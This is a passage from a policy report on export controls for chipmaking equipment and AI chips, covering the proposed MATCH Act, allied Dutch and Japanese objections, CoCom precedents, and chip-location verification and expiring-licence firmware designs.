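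The Dutch and Japanese rules came out of a January 2023 deal with Washington that the three governments never published. Japan and the Netherlands then each wrote their own regulation, the Netherlands reluctantly. *Why ASML is the EU's most Important Bargaining Chip*, from IEP@BU, a policy institute at Bocconi University, describes heavy American pressure on the Dutch, including a threat to American support for Ukraine, and little help from the larger EU countries.

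Japan's rules took effect in July 2023 and the Dutch rules in September, and some existing Dutch licences stayed valid until the end of the year. China's share of ASML's machine sales rose from 8 per cent in the first quarter to 46 per cent in the third. ASML said it was largely filling old orders, but the delay between the deal and the rules taking effect gave Chinese buyers time to take delivery.

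Dutch officials can also tighten or loosen controls without a new regulation. The Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2025) describes individual licences, which cover a known product, buyer, use and value, and global licences, which cover a series of products for several users and run for a year. When a global licence expires, or the exporter has used up its value, officials assess a new application.

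### Servicing the machines China already has

A chip works without its maker's help, but a lithography machine needs spare parts, software updates and regular adjustment by specialists. Governments can therefore limit the use of machines that have already been exported by restricting their servicing.

The allies restrict the servicing of chipmaking equipment less than the United States does. *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, from the Chinese technology newsletter ChinaTalk, explains that American toolmakers may not service equipment in the Chinese factories concerned. ASML and Tokyo Electron still may, even for machines their governments would no longer let them sell. CNAS (2026) cites expert assessments that China would struggle to keep its lithography machines running without outside servicing. FDD Action (2026), a lobbying group that supports a servicing ban, argues that a ban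 could make Huawei's existing machines obsolete within a few years.

That forecast is plausible but untested. Chinese factories lost American servicing in October 2022 but kept producing with American tools, partly by finding parts elsewhere and training their own engineers. Lithography machines are harder to maintain because no Chinese company makes comparable ones, so a servicing cut-off would probably reduce output more. But China has had years to stock up on spare parts, and the warning period before any ban would give it more time.

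### The MATCH Act, step by step

The MATCH Act, a bill in the defence package, gives allied governments a deadline to match American controls on chipmaking equipment. If they miss it, the United States extends its own controls to their companies.

The dates below follow the U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), introduced in April. They assume that the president signs the defence bill on 21 December 2026 and that negotiators have kept these deadlines.

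| Day | Date | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21 December 2026 | Officials must start negotiating with allied governments |
| 60 | 19 February 2027 | Officials send Congress a list of the equipment and Chinese factories covered |
| 90 | 21 March 2027 | They brief Congress on the talks, possible incentives and which countries have not acted |
| 150 | 20 May 2027 | They certify that all the allies have matching controls, or name those that do not |
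| 240 | 18 August 2027 | Latest date for that decision if officials use the single delay of up to 90 days |
| | 21 December 2031 | The act expires |

The Commerce and State departments can use the delay only if the defence and energy secretaries agree. The two departments must also certify that an ally is taking "concrete, verifiable steps" and report what they have done to prevent stockpiling.

An ally has to require licences for the listed equipment anywhere in China and refuse them. It also has to block exports and servicing to "covered" factories, meaning those that make advanced chips or have links to Huawei, SMIC and certain other companies. The list must include every DUV immersion machine, whatever its overlay (how precisely it lines up one layer of a chip with the next). Dutch and Japanese rules use technical limits of this kind to restrict some machines more than others.

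Servicing has a very broad definition. It includes remote help, training, software updates and even passing on good maintenance practice.

If an ally does not comply, BIS can claim authority over the machine itself or restrict the American components that go into it. The Office of Rep. Maggie Goodlander's *Goodlander Helps Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive Chipmaking Equipment* describes the first option as applying the foreign direct product rule. ASML would find component restrictions hard to avoid, because its subsidiary Cymer makes light sources in San Diego for ASML's DUV machines.

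The bill's legal claim covers any foreign product that contains controlled American content, in any amount, or a chip that was presumably made using American technology, so it would cover nearly all modern machines.

#### Where officials could stall

The House text requires the certification or list by day 150, but it sets no separate deadline for the regulations that extend American controls. Officials could name the Netherlands in May and still be drafting the regulations in the autumn. Outsiders could do little to speed them up, because the bill adopts ECRA's exemption from ordinary judicial review.

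The U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) requires a separate decision on each country, which is better because Japan could comply without waiting for the Netherlands. But before BIS can act against a country, officials must certify that they have exhausted diplomacy and that more delay would materially undermine national security. An administration that wanted to avoid a quarrel could say that talks were continuing, and would then be unable to make either certification. The Act does not provide for that situation.

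If an ally weakens its controls after the United States has lifted its own, U.S. officials must reimpose the American controls within 60 days. The 60 days start when officials formally determine that the ally has weakened its controls, so they can delay the deadline by not making that determination. The House version also cites the wrong subsection for the controls to be reimposed, and the Senate version corrects this error.

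A stronger law would automatically extend American controls to an ally's equipment from day 150 unless officials certified that the ally had adopted matching controls. To exempt the ally, officials would have to sign a statement that Congress could check.

Even if the timetable holds, Chinese customers will have a long time to stockpile. ASML expects China to provide about 20 per cent of its sales this year, and its total sales were €11.7 billion in the third quarter (Quell, 2026, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*). At that rate Chinese customers would spend about €6 billion over 240 days, and they would have good reason to spend more. The Dutch government could prevent this by slowing its licences during the talks, which may be the most useful thing American negotiators could ask for first.

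The five-year expiry date is also a problem because it falls in late December 2031, almost three years into the next presidential term and about when Congress usually passes the defence bill. If that bill were a few weeks late, the act would lapse before Congress could renew it.

#### The softer rule on servicing

Negotiators have weakened the servicing provision. The April texts required BIS to refuse every licence to service equipment in a covered factory. Faisal reported on 4 December that companies such as ASML would need American permission to service restricted tools in China instead of facing an outright ban.

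Much depends on the licence policy attached to this permission. If Congress leaves that policy to BIS, officials could approve routine servicing even though the statute appears strict. Washington could also offer approvals to Beijing or The Hague in trade talks. One advantage of the change is that ASML could keep its engineers in Chinese factories and repair machines that make simple chips for cars. A careful drafter would allow servicing of those machines and write the refusal of licences for advanced factories into the statute.

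### Foreign-owned factories in China

The House and Senate texts both exempt existing foreign-owned factories in China from the nationwide ban. The factory must have existed when the act became law, and its owner and ultimate parent must be headquartered outside the countries of concern. This protects the Samsung and SK Hynix plants and TSMC's factory in Nanjing.

Without the exemption, Seoul would have had a strong reason to oppose the bill, and a sudden loss of equipment could have raised memory prices worldwide. But the text does not limit how far an exempt plant may expand or upgrade, so a factory that existed in 2026 could in principle be much larger in 2031. The exemption ends if a Chinese company buys the plant, but by then the machines would already be inside China.

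Samsung and SK Hynix also need American approval for their Chinese plants. At the end of 2025, BIS replaced their open-ended permission to import American equipment with annual licences, starting with 2026. These licences let Washington limit upgrades, but they also give the companies a reason to lobby each year.

The House text is stricter about factories with Chinese connections. It covers any plant that Huawei has ever owned or controlled, so Huawei could not free a factory from restrictions by selling it, as it did with Honor. It also covers plants with links to Chinese toolmakers, including joint development agreements. Read literally, that clause could cover Samsung's plant in Xi'an if Samsung signed such an agreement, because the exemption for foreign-owned factories does not apply to that part of the definition. Congress probably did not intend this, and the final text should make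 that clear.

### The allies' objections

Dutch opposition has become much louder as the defence bill has advanced. In June the trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, took his concerns to Congress in person, a step he called "exceptional", according to The Star's *The Netherlands lobbies US to drop chip curbs* (2026). By late November he was telling the Dutch parliament that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" and that the cabinet was preparing for the bill to pass. Prime Minister Rob Jetten, standing beside President Emmanuel Macron of France, called the restrictions "extremely unwise", according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten calls US MATCH Act chip restrictions 'extremely unwise'* (2026).

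Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Dutch position at a meeting of EU trade ministers on 30 November, according to Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026), which cited Politico. Maros Sefcovic, the EU trade commissioner, said controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed".

Jetten also wants to discuss the bill with Trump at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, according to Nieuws.nl's *Jetten wil ASML bespreken met Trump op G20 in Miami* (2026). Congress may have settled the text by then, but the meeting could still matter because Trump's officials would decide whether a new Dutch rule was strict enough to satisfy the act.

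#### Lost sales

Up to $9 billion of ASML's sales are at risk, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026), citing the Dutch business newspaper *Het Financieele Dagblad*. That is roughly a year of ASML's sales to China at the third-quarter rate.

ASML can bear the loss better than it could a few years ago. China's share of its sales has been falling, and Hoogeveen and Sjoerdsma (2026), in *Vragen van het lid Hoogeveen (JA21)*, a set of parliamentary questions and answers, put it at 33 per cent for 2025. The 27 per cent given earlier is probably lower because it also counts servicing revenue. Demand for AI chips has pushed ASML's total sales to a record, and its quarterly profit has more than doubled in a year to €5 billion. ASML would sell some of the machines that China did not buy to other customers. But it could not replace the income from servicing machines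 in China, and Zeiss and other suppliers would share the loss.

Tokyo Electron may have more to lose. It earned about two-fifths of its revenue in China in the year to March 2025.

Dutch members of parliament also warned Congress in a letter that the bill risked harming American interests by undermining the technological lead it aims to protect, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (2026). Chinese toolmakers would probably gain customers, money and experience, the same mechanism that defenders of Nvidia's sales describe. The argument is weaker for lithography than for AI chips, because Chinese lithography machines meet so little of the country's demand that a factory without ASML machines has few alternatives. It is stronger for etching and deposition, where Chinese companies already compete.

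#### Sovereignty

The Dutch government accepts that uncontrolled exports of advanced chip technology are a security risk, but objects that the United States would be making law for Dutch companies. In answers to parliament, Sjoerdsma (2026) added that EU export rules do not single out countries, that officials judge each application on its merits, and that export control is not an export ban.

This conflicts with a rule that tells officials to refuse every application for China. Congress has left room for a compromise, because both texts accept policies with "the same practical effect". Dutch officials could examine each application separately and conclude each time that the machine would help to make advanced chips for an unacceptable user, which would in practice be a ban. But the ban would depend on officials continuing to reach that conclusion, and a later government could change it without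 amending any regulation.

Sefcovic also argued that European controls are effective and that there is "no leakage". He may be right that companies follow the rules, but the American complaint is mostly about sales and servicing that those rules allow.

The EU could also use its own laws to resist. It has a blocking statute, which forbids European companies to comply with certain foreign laws, and an instrument for responding to economic coercion. Sjoerdsma said the cabinet would not speculate on using such tools against the bill. A blocking order would force ASML to choose between European and American law, and the company would probably follow American law because it could not quickly replace Cymer.

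#### Chinese retaliation

ASML could face Chinese penalties for refusing to service a machine, as well as American penalties for servicing it. Sjoerdsma told parliament about a Chinese decree against foreign laws that apply beyond their own borders. The decree allows Beijing to retaliate, and China has announced a list of foreign organisations and people that help to apply such laws.

The Dutch recently faced retaliation. Nexperia, based in Nijmegen, makes cheap, simple chips in huge numbers for cars and appliances. Its owner, Wingtech, is a Chinese company that the United States put on the Entity List in December 2024. The Affiliates Rule would have extended the Entity List restrictions to Nexperia.

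On 30 September 2025, the day BIS published the rule, the Dutch government used a 1952 emergency law to take power over Nexperia's major decisions, saying it feared that the Chinese chief executive was moving technology and production out of Europe. A Dutch court suspended him a week later. American officials had told the Dutch that June that he would probably have to leave if Nexperia was to avoid the restrictions, but the Dutch government denied acting under American pressure.

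China blocked exports from Nexperia's plant in Dongguan, which packages most of the company's chips. Carmakers in Europe, Japan and North America soon warned of shortages, and Honda cut production. After the truce between Trump and Xi paused the Affiliates Rule, China began to allow chip exports again, and the Dutch government suspended its order on 19 November.

The company did not recover so quickly. Its Chinese unit declared independence from Nexperia Europe and is buying wafers from Chinese suppliers, according to a Reuters report carried by Euronext. Sjoerdsma said the two governments were cooperating well, but that the two halves of the company had to reach a lasting settlement themselves.

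The affair was about ownership, so it is an imperfect guide to a dispute over lithography. But it showed The Hague that China can hurt European carmakers within weeks over a dispute unrelated to cars, and that Washington may settle its own side of such a dispute without its allies.

### Three ways to hold allies to a control

#### Informal deals

The 2023 deal is the best recent example of an informal arrangement. It was quick to make, and because it was secret, the Dutch and Japanese governments could present their rules as their own decisions. Those rules are still in force almost four years later, longer than most recent American controls have lasted.

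The arrangement's main weakness is that nobody outside the three governments knows what they promised. Congress cannot tell whether the Dutch government broke a promise on servicing or never made one. Each country also set its own technical limits, which left the gaps that the MATCH Act is meant to close.

Pax Silica, an initiative that the State Department launched in December 2025 to reduce reliance on China for chips and AI, adds little to the controls. Japan and South Korea joined at the start, and the Netherlands signed in June 2026, during the visit on which Sjoerdsma lobbied against the MATCH Act. Digital Pakistan interprets the signing as an attempt to show Congress that the Netherlands was already a reliable partner. The founding declaration states shared aims but contains no list of goods to control and no duty to refuse a licence, so the Netherlands can keep all its promises under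 it and still let ASML service Huawei's suppliers.

#### A written agreement with joint lists

The closest precedent is CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, which the United States and its allies used from 1949 to 1994 to restrict trade with communist countries. By the end it had 17 members, including the Netherlands and Japan. It was not based on a treaty, but its members agreed on detailed lists of restricted goods. A member that wanted to sell a listed item had to ask for an exception, and any other member could block the exception.

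Members accepted this partly because they feared the Soviet Union and partly because they depended on the United States. Under a 1951 American law, countries that shipped strategic goods to the Soviet bloc could lose their American aid, but presidents preferred to grant exceptions, and no ally lost its aid this way.

Agreement broke down when the United States asked for more than the others thought necessary. During the Korean War the members adopted a tougher list for China than for the Soviet Union. Britain dropped the extra restrictions in 1957, and most other members followed. The United States kept its own embargo on China until 1971.

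The Toshiba-Kongsberg case exposed a different weakness, slow enforcement by a member government. In the early 1980s Toshiba Machine, a Japanese company, sold the Soviet Union milling machines that could shape quieter submarine propellers. Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned arms maker, supplied the computer controls. CoCom's rules barred the sale, so Toshiba Machine told Japanese officials that the machines were simpler models. An employee of a trading company involved in the deal informed CoCom in December 1985. Japan's government at first accepted Toshiba Machine's denial, and acted only in 1987, after heavy American pressure.

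By then it was too late to prosecute the main shipments, and the court fined the company only ¥2 million. But Japan raised the maximum prison term for such offences from three years to five and hired more inspectors. In 1988 Congress barred the US government from buying Toshiba and Kongsberg products for three years. CoCom survived, and enforcement improved.

A joint list seems to be only as good as the weakest national licensing office. Allies also seem to tolerate American penalties more easily when a company has broken a rule that its own government agreed to. ASML's servicing in China is lawful under Dutch rules, so the Dutch government would see an American penalty for it very differently.

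CoCom ended in March 1994 because its members no longer agreed on an enemy. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, has 42 members, who must all agree before the control lists change. Russia, a founding member, can therefore stop a new technology from being added. Each member decides its own licences, whereas under CoCom one government could block another's sale of a listed item.

Sjoerdsma still names Wassenaar as a place to coordinate export controls. Its members can use it to share information and good practice, but they cannot reach a new agreement on advanced chipmaking there while Russia has a veto.

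In 2024 Britain, France, Japan and others adopted similar national controls on quantum computers and some advanced chip technology. BIS then exempted countries with matching rules from some American licence requirements. A new agreement could do this on a larger scale, with a shared control list and easier trade for countries that apply it.

The group for chipmaking equipment could be small. The United States, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany would cover most of the equipment China cannot make for itself, and Taiwan would need some form of association. The members would have to agree on which machines and factories are covered, what servicing is allowed, and how quickly each member must act when a gap appears. The Senate's MATCH Act describes an agreement of this kind as "the best and most sustainable path to alignment" and would have officials consider positive incentives,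 but it does not provide any.

#### The foreign direct product rule as a threat

In 2024 the Biden administration warned the Dutch and Japanese governments that it might apply the foreign direct product rule to their toolmakers. The Dutch took over licensing of two older immersion machines that September. When BIS extended the rule to more foreign chipmaking equipment in December, it exempted the Netherlands and Japan but not South Korea.

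The threat therefore secured some concessions without a public dispute, but it did not end servicing. It worked partly because the exemption let the allies keep control of their own licences.

Carrying out such a threat is riskier. In June 1982 Ronald Reagan banned foreign companies from supplying equipment based on American technology for the Soviet gas pipeline to Europe. Britain, France, West Germany and Italy told their companies to honour their contracts. In September a court in The Hague ordered Sensor, the Dutch subsidiary of an American company, to deliver its goods despite the American ban. Reagan lifted the restrictions in November.

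The United States is in a stronger position this time. ASML needs American parts and customers more than the pipeline suppliers did, and European governments share some of the concern about China's military. ASML would find it hard to follow a European order to ignore American law. The political result could still be similar, because a president facing both a united EU and Chinese retaliation might look for a way to avoid applying the act.

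The threat of American controls is most useful for securing a written agreement. A deadline gives The Hague and Tokyo a reason to negotiate, and a promise to remove American jurisdiction gives them something to gain. If Washington imposes the controls without an agreement, an ally will cooperate as little as it can, and BIS will have to detect violations abroad without local customs officers' help.

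### Would allied controls survive an American reversal?

Some restrictions on allied exports would end as soon as the United States withdrew its own rules. The ban on selling Korean HBM to China is an American rule, so BIS could end it without asking Seoul, and Samsung and SK Hynix would then be free to sell unless the Korean government introduced its own ban. The same applies to any Dutch or Japanese equipment that the MATCH Act brings under American authority, because no local rule would automatically replace the American one.

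Controls are more likely to last when they are in an ally's own law. The Dutch and Japanese licensing rules stayed in place while Washington loosened its policy on the H20 and the H200. Removing those rules would take a public decision in each country, and each government has its own security reasons for keeping them. This is the strongest case for making allies pass their own rules, even if the American ones are stricter as written.

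An ally is unlikely to keep stricter controls than Washington's for long. Dutch ministers already have to explain why ASML should give up Chinese customers while Nvidia may apply to sell them H200s. If a US president traded away the Blackwell ban, the restrictions on ASML would become very hard to defend in parliament. The Dutch reversal over Nexperia suggests that an ally might then retreat quickly, although the shortage of car chips probably influenced that decision more than the suspension of the Affiliates Rule did.

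The MATCH Act protects against allies weakening their controls, but not against an American president weakening U.S. controls. A written agreement could cover both. It could, for example, release the allies from their commitments if the United States licenses chips above an agreed limit. American toolmakers would then have a strong reason to oppose such licenses, because ASML and Tokyo Electron could return to the Chinese market before they did. But if the president approved the licenses anyway, all the controls could collapse at once.

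CoCom's method carries less of that risk. Every member, including the United States, would need the others' consent before selling a listed product to China. The Dutch government would gain a say over Nvidia's largest Chinese orders, which many in Congress would find hard to accept. In return, a president who wanted to trade chips for magnets would first have to persuade the Dutch, Japanese and South Korean governments, or openly break an agreement with them.

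## Building verification into the chips

Licences, statutes and agreements with allies govern the sale of a chip. Once the chip is abroad, officials rely on paperwork, tips and occasional visits to locate it, and smugglers exploit this. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), an interview with a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, cites an estimate that smugglers moved more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025.

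Engineers have proposed adding functions to chips, or to their firmware (the low-level software that starts and runs them), that report where a chip is or limit what its owner can do with it. These hardware-enabled mechanisms keep working after the sale, but they are still exposed to lobbying and trade bargaining, because a president or a chipmaker can put pressure on whoever holds the cryptographic keys and decides what the firmware does. How well they withstand that pressure also depends on whether the limits stay in force or lapse when nobody acts.

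| Mechanism | What it does | Stage in December 2026 | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location software | Shows that a chip is near a known server | Nvidia offers a version | A chip without the software runs normally |
| Compulsory firmware | Stops the chip from starting without approved firmware that includes the check | Signed firmware is standard, a compulsory location check is not | The check stays on in new chips, and older chips run without it |
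| Expiring licences | Slow or stop the chip when its licence runs out | Published designs | The chip stops |
| Link limits | Let a chip connect at full speed only to a fixed group | Published designs | The limit stays on |
| Proof of computation | Records evidence of what the chip did | Published designs | Nobody checks the records |

### Locating a chip by signal timing

The most promising way to locate a chip is to measure how quickly it answers a message:

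1. A trusted server at a known position sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key that its maker stored inside it, and returns the signature.
3. The server notes how long the reply took and checks the signature against the maker's records, which identifies the chip.

Because the number is random, nobody can prepare the reply in advance. Light covers about 200 km per millisecond in optical fibre. If the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the message had at most 5 milliseconds to travel each way, so the chip is within 1,000 km of the server:

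Greatest possible distance = 200 km × (reply time in milliseconds ÷ 2)

Delay can only make a chip look farther away. Busy routers, indirect cables and slow processing all lengthen the reply time, as does an owner who deliberately holds the reply back, but no signal can travel faster than light. The owner of a chip in Shenzhen can therefore stall until the circle of possible locations is too large to prove anything, but cannot make the chip appear to be in Singapore. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* favours timing over GPS, which is much more precise, because GPS signals are easier to fake.

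A strict check should also allow for links that do not use fibre. Light travels through air or empty space at about 300 km per millisecond, so a reply in 10 milliseconds proves only that the chip is within 1,500 km.

Timing a chip's replies to a server locates the chip precisely enough for most export enforcement. The Chinese island of Hainan is nearly 2,000 km from Singapore, so a chip there would need at least 13 milliseconds to answer a server in Singapore by any route, and about 20 by fibre. A chip in the Malaysian state of Johor, just across the strait from Singapore, should answer within a few milliseconds.

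One server is enough if the circle within which it places the chip does not reach a forbidden country. Finding a chip's actual position would take at least three servers, but BIS mainly needs to know that the chip is not in China. Cables rarely run straight, so a real reply might take twice the minimum time in fibre. On that assumption, one server in Singapore could confirm that chips up to about 650 km away are outside forbidden countries. That range includes Kuala Lumpur but not Jakarta. Large data centres cluster in a limited number of regions, so a few dozen servers, with spares for outages, would probably cover most of them.

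Confirming that a chip is outside China is harder near the Chinese border. Hanoi is about 130 km from China, so a chip there would have to answer a server in the same city in under a millisecond. Computing the signature may take longer than that, and each extra millisecond adds 100 km or more to the radius within which the chip could be. Designers can reduce this problem by timing a very simple exchange and having the chip sign a record of it afterwards. Otherwise officials would need a trusted server inside the data centre, or an inspector.

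IAPS estimated that a software-only system would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. That is very little compared with the price of the chips, but it excludes the cost of investigators to follow up on the results.

### What timing checks miss

A smuggler can disconnect a chip from the internet, so the check works only if officials have a register of exported chips and investigate those that don't respond. If the register held a million chips and 1 per cent didn't respond in a given month for innocent reasons, such as repairs, BIS would have to distinguish the smuggled chips from 10,000 legitimate ones.

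CSET's researchers tested whether the main alternatives were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. They considered in-person, video and mail-in inspections, inventory software and several kinds of geolocation. Only physical inspections and timing checks met all four requirements. The researchers then simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and timing checks detected at least as many diverted chips per dollar as inspections in every one.

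That result strongly favours timing checks, but it depends on the costs and smuggling rates the researchers assumed, and nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected. Tavenner reports that the researchers also think timing checks have serious limitations and recommend following them up with inspections.

A further objection is that a chip's location is weak evidence of who is using it. An article in Tech Policy Press notes that a chip in Singapore could be serving an American company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. This is true, and it is a reason to regulate rented computing as well, as BIS now does. But a chip's disappearance from Singapore is still just as important.

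Tampering limits every mechanism in this section. In 2025, academic researchers with physical access and inexpensive equipment defeated security features in server processors from Intel and AMD. Protection therefore depends partly on how expensive it is to repeat an attack across thousands of chips. A few hundred compromised chips would matter little to national AI capability, but a cheap method that worked on every chip would defeat the verification system.

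### Nvidia's tracking software

In December 2025 Nvidia announced software that could monitor the power use, temperature, errors and location of chips in data centres. It described the software as an opt-in service that customers would install themselves. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* pointed out that the company could not use it to switch off a chip that turned up in China, and that making it optional limited its use against smugglers.

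Nvidia released the software, now called Fleet Intelligence, in May 2026. A small program on each server sends data to Nvidia's cloud service. On the newest chips, it also performs attestation, cryptographic proof that a chip is genuine and running unaltered software. The chip measures its firmware and settings and signs the result. An Nvidia service then compares the result with the expected values and returns a pass or fail. Nvidia runs this check daily or on request.

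Fleet Intelligence supports attestation only on Blackwell chips and their successor, Vera Rubin. It can monitor the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200, but cannot use attestation to prove a Hopper chip's identity. The H100 can already attest in Nvidia's confidential-computing mode, which protects data during processing, so Nvidia could probably close at least part of this gap without new hardware.

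Attestation identifies the chip that is responding but not its location. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that Fleet Intelligence estimates location from server data and signal delay. NVIDIA's release announcement does not mention signal timing and gives no margin of error for location.

On 30 November 2026, three days before Huang testified to the Senate, NVIDIA announced that it would require Fleet Intelligence for "neoclouds" (newer cloud companies that mostly rent out AI chips) outside the United States. An earlier Tom's Hardware report, *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, described a similar condition for cloud firms in the region that wanted official partner status.

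The service covers a little over 100,000 data-centre chips, equal to about a twentieth of Nvidia's H200 sales alone. The new requirement will add more, but it does not apply to other kinds of buyers, and a distributor or front company without a cloud business may never install the software.

Nvidia holds all the keys, runs the checking service and decides which customers must join. It could drop the requirement by changing its terms. Nvidia describes the tool as a way for customers to verify their chips for BIS audits, which is weaker than a system that alerts BIS when a chip goes missing. The company has a strong reason to keep the policy while Congress is watching, but much less once Congress turns to other issues.

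The requirement does weaken one argument against a legal mandate, that tracking may not be feasible. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called mandatory tracking "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat and former physicist who has worked with Nvidia on the technical questions, told MIT Technology Review that company representatives had privately said they could do it. Foster added that they never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine. Less than three weeks later, Nvidia announced the requirement for neoclouds.

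### The Chip Security Act

In May 2025, Senator Tom Cotton and Representative Bill Huizenga, both Republicans, introduced the Chip Security Act, the chip-tracking bill in the defence package. The Senate text from that month gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on covered chips.

The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 is slower and looser. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a critique by a blogger without legal training, compares the two texts and quotes the main clauses. The dates in the table assume that the president signs the March text unchanged on 21 December 2026.

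| Step | May 2025 | March 2026 | Latest date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security mechanism for exported chips | 180 days | 1 year | 21 December 2027 |
| Rule on reporting possible diversion and tampering | 180 days | 1 year | 21 December 2027 |
| Assessment of stronger mechanisms | 1 year | 2 years | 21 December 2028 |
| Decision to require stronger mechanisms | Commerce must act | Commerce may act, within 2 years of the assessment | 21 December 2030 |

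A year is a defensible deadline for the first step, because *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, an IAPS implementation guide by Avellar, selects checks that officials could put in place in about that time. The timing of the later steps is harder to defend. If Commerce uses its full two years, the assessment will arrive a month before Trump's term ends, and the next administration will decide whether to act on it.

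The March text also lets Commerce choose from a wide range of mechanisms, including software, hardware and on-site audits or inventories. Faisal reported on 4 December that the bill would direct the department to require "location tracking or inventory monitoring". Inventory tools are not secure enough by CSET's criteria. An administration that wanted little to change could accept customers' own counts of their chips and still comply with the law.

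Rehman also objects that the audits need only be "periodic". Scheduled inspections give a smuggler time to borrow chips or move them back before each visit, so at least some should be unannounced, as some nuclear inspections are.

The requirement applies when someone exports or re-exports a chip, or transfers it within a foreign country, so it would not cover chips already abroad unless someone re-exported or transferred them. The 2025 bill also defined covered chips by their classification numbers on the BIS control list, as CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* describes. A chip that BIS removed from the list could therefore lose its tracking requirement.

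The reporting rule is the strongest part of the March text. It would require a report to BIS whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has not gone to a forbidden destination, after reasonable time for checks or repairs, even if there is no evidence of diversion. The text also allows Commerce to keep a record of every exported chip's location and user. That record should be mandatory, because BIS cannot notice a missing chip without it.

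Congress could protect the bill against delay by including a fallback requirement. If Commerce had not issued its rule after a year, exporters would have to use timing checks that met CSET's four criteria. BIS would then have to act to weaken the requirement, whereas under the March text it could do so by choosing the easiest option.

### Firmware that the chip needs to start

Owners can remove or ignore ordinary tracking software. Firmware is harder to avoid because Nvidia's chips already accept only firmware with the company's digital signature. Nvidia could put a location check in that firmware and design new chips that won't start without it. The chips would also have to reject older firmware, or owners could reinstall a version without the check.

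Nobody could force the firmware update on chips already in the field, because their owners would have to install it and a smuggler would not. Nvidia could add pressure by making new versions of its drivers and programming tools require the new firmware. Owners who refused would gradually lose performance and support, but this would take years to matter.

Once new chips ship with the check, it stays on unless someone removes it, which makes it much more durable than an optional program. But Nvidia, which alone can sign the firmware, can also remove the check with an update. A White House that wanted the check gone would have to persuade only Nvidia, which would probably be glad to agree. A statute should therefore make it an offence to remove or weaken the check, and require the maker to notify Congress before it releases firmware that changes how the check works. Outside experts could also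 compare each release with the last.

Foster planned to go further in 2025. According to Reuters, his bill would have directed regulators to write rules for tracking chips and for preventing chips without a proper export licence from starting. He argued that much of the tracking technology was already in Nvidia's chips, and independent experts whom Reuters interviewed agreed.

### Licences that expire

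A chip that needs a licence to start could also need that licence renewed regularly. Researchers call this offline licensing because the chip does not need an internet connection. *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* (Kulp, Gonzales, Smith and colleagues at RAND, 2024) proposed it, and *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design for Offline Licensing* (Petrie, 2024) described a version for existing hardware.

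The regulator signs a short file that identifies one chip and allows it to do a limited amount of computation. The owner loads the file, the chip checks the signature, and a counter in protected memory records how much of the allowance is left. When the allowance runs out, the chip slows down or stops until the owner loads a new file. Because the chip counts computation rather than time, it doesn't need a clock that the owner cannot alter.

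The H100 can perform about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second. An allowance for 90 days at full speed would therefore be:

990 × 10¹² × 90 × 86,400 ≈ 7.7 × 10²¹ operations

The same licence would last 180 days on a chip that was busy half the time. The regulator could grant a smaller allowance if it wanted the licence to run out sooner.

Petrie thought a firmware version might be ready within a year on chips with some common security features, and that the H100 appeared to have them. He acknowledged that this version would be vulnerable to physical attack, though the cost might make it difficult to attack thousands of chips. His paper presents a design but reports no test on working chips.

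Expiring licences come closest to letting a government recall chips after delivery. Suppose China had received every H200 that the January 2026 cap allowed. Without expiring licences, the chips would work for perhaps five years whatever Washington later decided. With 90-day licences, a new president could stop almost all of them within about three months by refusing to renew, if they were running at full speed. A president who wanted to keep the trade going would have to renew each chip's licence about 20 times over the chip's life.

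The limit therefore stays on by default, but a friendly administration could issue a single licence with an allowance larger than the chip could use in its lifetime. To prevent that, Congress would have to cap the allowance and forbid advance renewals. Each renewal would also be a chance to bargain, like each expiry date in the suspension of the Affiliates Rule.

The same default would alarm friendly buyers. If foreign data centres had depended on 30-day licences from BIS, many could have stopped working during the 43-day US government shutdown in autumn 2025. A practical system would need a reserve allowance and automatic renewal for trusted countries, and both would weaken the limit.

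Splitting the keys could protect against one government's whims. Suppose the United States, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany each held a key, and a chip accepted a licence only with three signatures. An American president could then neither renew Chinese licences alone nor block renewals that three allies wanted to grant. Requiring all five signatures would give each government a veto, as CoCom did, but one lost key or one angry government could then stop every chip.

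The licence check fails if Nvidia can sign firmware that skips it, because Nvidia's key would then override the five governments' keys. Designers could put the check into circuits that no update can alter, but then nobody could fix a mistake in it. They could also require several signatures on firmware, but then Nvidia would need other parties' permission to repair its own products.

Beijing has discouraged purchases of chips that had no such mechanism, so it is unlikely to buy many that Washington could shut off at the end of any quarter. Expiring licences would therefore work mostly as a ban on sales to China. They would be more useful in the Gulf or Southeast Asia, where Washington wants to sell but fears that chips or computing power will end up with Chinese firms.

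### Limiting links and proving what a chip computed

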